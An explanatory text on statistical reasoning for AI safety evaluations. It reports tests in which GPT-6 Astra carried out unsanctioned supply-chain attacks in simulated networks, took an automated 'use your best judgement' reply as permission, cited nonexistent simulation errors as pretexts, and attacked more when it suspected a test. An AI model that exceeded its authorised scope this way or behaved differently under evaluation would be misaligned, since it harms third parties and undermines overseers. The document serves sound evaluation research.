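AISI used a matched comparison when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). It put the model in simulations of difficult security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computer network, so no real systems were at risk. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and counted how often the model attacked open-source software outside its assigned targets.

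The standard instructions listed what the model could attack and didn't mention the internet. In ten scenarios, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and the count fell to 4 of 49.

The model and scenarios were the same, so the added sentence is the obvious explanation. The reduction was 44 points, with a margin of about 16 if the runs were independent. Because there were only ten scenarios, a sign test across them would be more cautious. It would give a *p*-value of 0.002 if the rate fell in all ten scenarios and 0.02 if it fell in nine.

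AISI picked these ten scenarios because Astra misbehaved in them most often in early testing, so 52% isn't a typical rate. The selection doesn't bias the comparison if the 50 runs without the sentence took place after the scenarios were picked. Clearer instructions helped a lot in these scenarios but didn't fully solve the problem.

Apollo Research's test of false data labels provides an even clearer comparison. OpenAI reports 17 failures in 10,000 ordinary runs and none in 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. If the explanation made no difference and the runs were independent, each failure would have had a one-in-three chance of landing among the ordinary runs, and the chance that all 17 did would be about one in 129 million. The result is nearly certain for the single research task used in all 30,000 runs, but it proves very little about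 other tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

AISI also ran its security scenarios on older OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

Chance in individual runs can't easily explain the 22.9-point gap between Astra and Sol. For this comparison, AISI used 90 of 100 AI-written scenarios and ran each one five times per model. That makes about 450 runs per model, though Souly and colleagues don't state the total. A few runs must have dropped out, because neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 450. If there were 450 independent runs per model, the interval for the gap would be 18 to 28 points. If all five runs of a scenario always agreed, there would be only 90 independent results per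 model, and the interval would be 12 to 34 points. The 0% for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of scenarios.

The other ten scenarios were the ones where Astra had misbehaved most, so leaving them out probably made the gap smaller. The interval also applies only to scenarios that the same AI model would write from the same instructions.

A difference this clear could have several causes. Astra may be more willing to break the rules, or it may be better at carrying out a plan. Some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck at an early stage, so a more capable model would complete more attacks even if both were equally willing. For the same reason, Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds.

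Beliefs about the test are another possible cause of the increase. Astra's reasoning mentioned more often than the older models' that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase, but they can't confidently say it does. Astra also justified attacks by citing nonexistent errors in the simulation. In one case, it claimed that a 64-character string had only 63 characters and must be fake. A stated reason may therefore be an excuse for an attack rather than its cause.

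The models also didn't receive the same messages. Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs in the ten scenarios where it misbehaved most. An automated reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Some of the gap may therefore come from a reply that only Astra received, and an operator who said no might have stopped Astra.

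AISI could test these explanations by changing one condition at a time for each model, as it did with the added sentence. For example, it could have the operator refuse permission or give every model a much larger budget.

AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) compares a wider range of models in simulations of this kind. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions most often. Opus 4.8 frequently reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its rates might have been higher in longer tests. When models held back, some reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules, while others ran into practical obstacles. Two models with the same attack rate could therefore behave very differently if those obstacles were removed.

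The ranking of Astra and Sol also depends on the task. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, where both models received the same tasks, Astra had 34 higher-severity flags and Sol had 73. If each model was flagged at most once per task, a sign test gives a *p*-value of at most about 0.0002, however many tasks had flags for both models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour.

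Both comparisons can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol on ordinary coding work and worse in a hard security challenge where it can reach the internet. Any claim that one of them is better aligned has to specify how much weight each situation gets.

### One training run is a sample of one

Even a controlled comparison of two models may not show that a training method works. Suppose a developer trains two models, one with a new safety method and one without, and a very large test finds failure rates of 4% with the method and 10% without it. The test measures these two models precisely. But training also involves chance, such as the random starting values and the order of the examples, so repeating it would produce a somewhat different model.

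If the failure rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of the same method will differ by 6 points or more about 16% of the time. The developer has only one result for each method, and more prompts won't change that. Five training runs per method would reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.2 points to 1.9.

This kind of variation can be large. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained an early language model 100 times on the same task, changing only the random elements. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66% on one kind of sentence that required attention to word order. Chang and colleagues' small models often had different weak points after separate training on the same data, which suggests that jailbreak results can vary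 in a similar way.

A customer choosing between two finished models can ignore this problem, because those are the models on offer. It also doesn't affect a test of an external filter, which leaves the model unchanged. It does matter for developers who make claims about training methods, but they can rarely afford to train a frontier model five times. They can repeat only the later, cheaper stages of training, or use small models, and then they must assume the result carries over to a full training run of a frontier model.

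### Rebuilt test sets

The best-known check of old scores against a rebuilt test set comes from image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two popular test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. The models' ranking stayed almost the same, so the old tests were much better for comparing models than for measuring their accuracy.

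The change in accuracy depended on how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues measured how often people picked an image as an example of its category. When they matched the new ImageNet images to the old ones on this measure, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on average. When they used the images people picked most often, it rose by about two.

Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw even in the matched version. Only a few people had rated each image, so some images had high ratings by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. Rebuilding a jailbreak set by keeping prompts that match the old ones on a judge's harmfulness ratings could lead to the same regression to the mean.

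In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested language models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems they wrote to match GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models did about as well on both. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K tended to lose more, a sign that some had partly memorised it.

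Close equivalents for safety prompts are harder to find. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages and differ considerably from those in its training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. This result supports the claim that Astra's robustness extends beyond familiar attacks, but the test did not repeat an earlier one with new prompts.

AISI's work on Astra comes closer, because AISI ran two versions of the same test. The version in OpenAI's system card gave the attack rate of 12.0%. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, partly by letting the AI model that ran it go back and correct mistakes Astra had noticed. The rate rose to 29.2%, far outside the first version's interval. The earlier count may have included milder actions, in which case the like-for-like increase was larger. Changing the test raised Astra's rate by 17 percentage points, three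 quarters of the gap between Astra and Sol.

Clearer instructions had a more consistent effect. In the first version, telling the model more explicitly to stay off the internet cut the count from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. In the second, the extra sentence cut it from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49 in the ten selected scenarios. The rate fell in both versions, but by a factor of 30 in the first and about six in the second.

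A rebuilt set has to be large enough to detect a change. If the true rate is 6% on old prompts and 12% on new ones, an evaluator needs about 350 prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Two sets of 100 could easily give similar results by chance, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the old score also applies to new prompts.

### Bounds on the failure rate

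Sometimes the evaluator has no prompts at all from part of the population. Suppose a developer has good tests for 90% of a product's use and finds a failure rate of 1% there. The other 10% consists of languages and tools that nobody has tested. If *u* is the failure rate in that part,

overall rate = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × *u*

Since *u* must lie between 0 and 100%, the overall rate must lie between 0.9% and 10.9%. These bounds require no assumption about the untested part, but the developer must know how much of the use is untested, and the tests must be a fair sample of the rest.

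The 1% also has sampling error. If it comes from ten failures in 1,000 independent tests, the Wilson interval for the tested part is 0.5% to 1.8%, which widens the overall range to 0.5% to 11.6%. More tests of the same kind can remove that extra width, but the range from 0.9% to 10.9% will remain until somebody tests the rest of the product.

The economist Charles Manski has developed bounds of this kind since the late 1980s, mainly for surveys with missing answers and for the effects of public policies. He starts with what the data alone imply and then adds assumptions one by one, so readers can see how much each one narrows the bounds.

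| Assumption about the untested 10% | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| It fails at least as often as the tested part | 1.0% to 10.9% |
| It fails at most ten times as often | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| It fails between one and ten times as often | 1.0% to 1.9% |
| It fails exactly as often | 1.0% |

A developer who reports 1% for the whole product is relying on the last row. Under Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. Most of the precision in this table comes from the limit of ten times, so the developer most needs to defend that assumption.

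A critic could object that a range of 0.9% to 10.9% may be too wide to use. If the company will release the product only when the failure rate is below 5%, the bounds don't show whether it should. The critic could add that somebody has to decide anyway, and that an expert's best guess is better than no answer.

Manski replies that a narrower range is no better a basis for the decision if the extra precision comes from an assumption nobody believes. Wide bounds can also be enough to decide. A company that accepts a failure rate of up to 15% can go ahead, and one with a limit of 0.5% can't. If the limit falls within the bounds, they show that the missing information is in the untested tenth, so another 10,000 tests of the familiar part would be a waste. The company could also switch off the untested languages and tools, leaving a product that fails 1% of the time.

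If the company can't do either, it can still use a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Manski has often recommended minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Suppose a release is worth 5 units, minus 1 for each percentage point in the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.9%, holding back would forgo 4.1 units. At 10.9%, releasing would lose 5.9 units. If these were the only two options, the company would hold back under this rule, but releasing to 41% of users would limit the worst regret to 2.4 units. The result depends on the values the company assigns to release and failures, but the company doesn't have to make up a failure rate.

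Bounds are much less useful for catastrophic failures. Even if tests cover 99.9% of use and find no failures there, the overall rate could still be up to 1,000 per million because of the remaining 0.1%. A developer who wants to claim fewer than one per million has to know something about the untested use or block it.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. In the 1950s, some critics of the research on smoking, including Fisher, suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers, a gene that explained all of this would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a gene.

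The same reasoning applies to Astra, whose attack rate was about 4.6 times Sol's. Suppose this gap arose only because Astra more often believed the environment was simulated, and that the two models had the same attack rate as each other both when they held this belief and when they didn't. The belief would then have to be at least 4.6 times as common in Astra's runs as in Sol's. This explanation fails if Sol held the belief in more than about 22% of its runs, because Astra would have to hold it in more than 100%.

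AISI could check this against the models' written reasoning, although a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%, a ratio of 3.4. The same ratio in the security scenarios would fall short of 4.6, but the ratio there could be quite different.

A similar calculation works for the limited budget. If more time had added nothing to Astra's 29.2%, Sol would have needed to complete attacks in another 22.9% of all its runs to catch up. Whether that is plausible depends on how many of Sol's runs stopped because the budget ran out and how many stopped because the model declined to attack.
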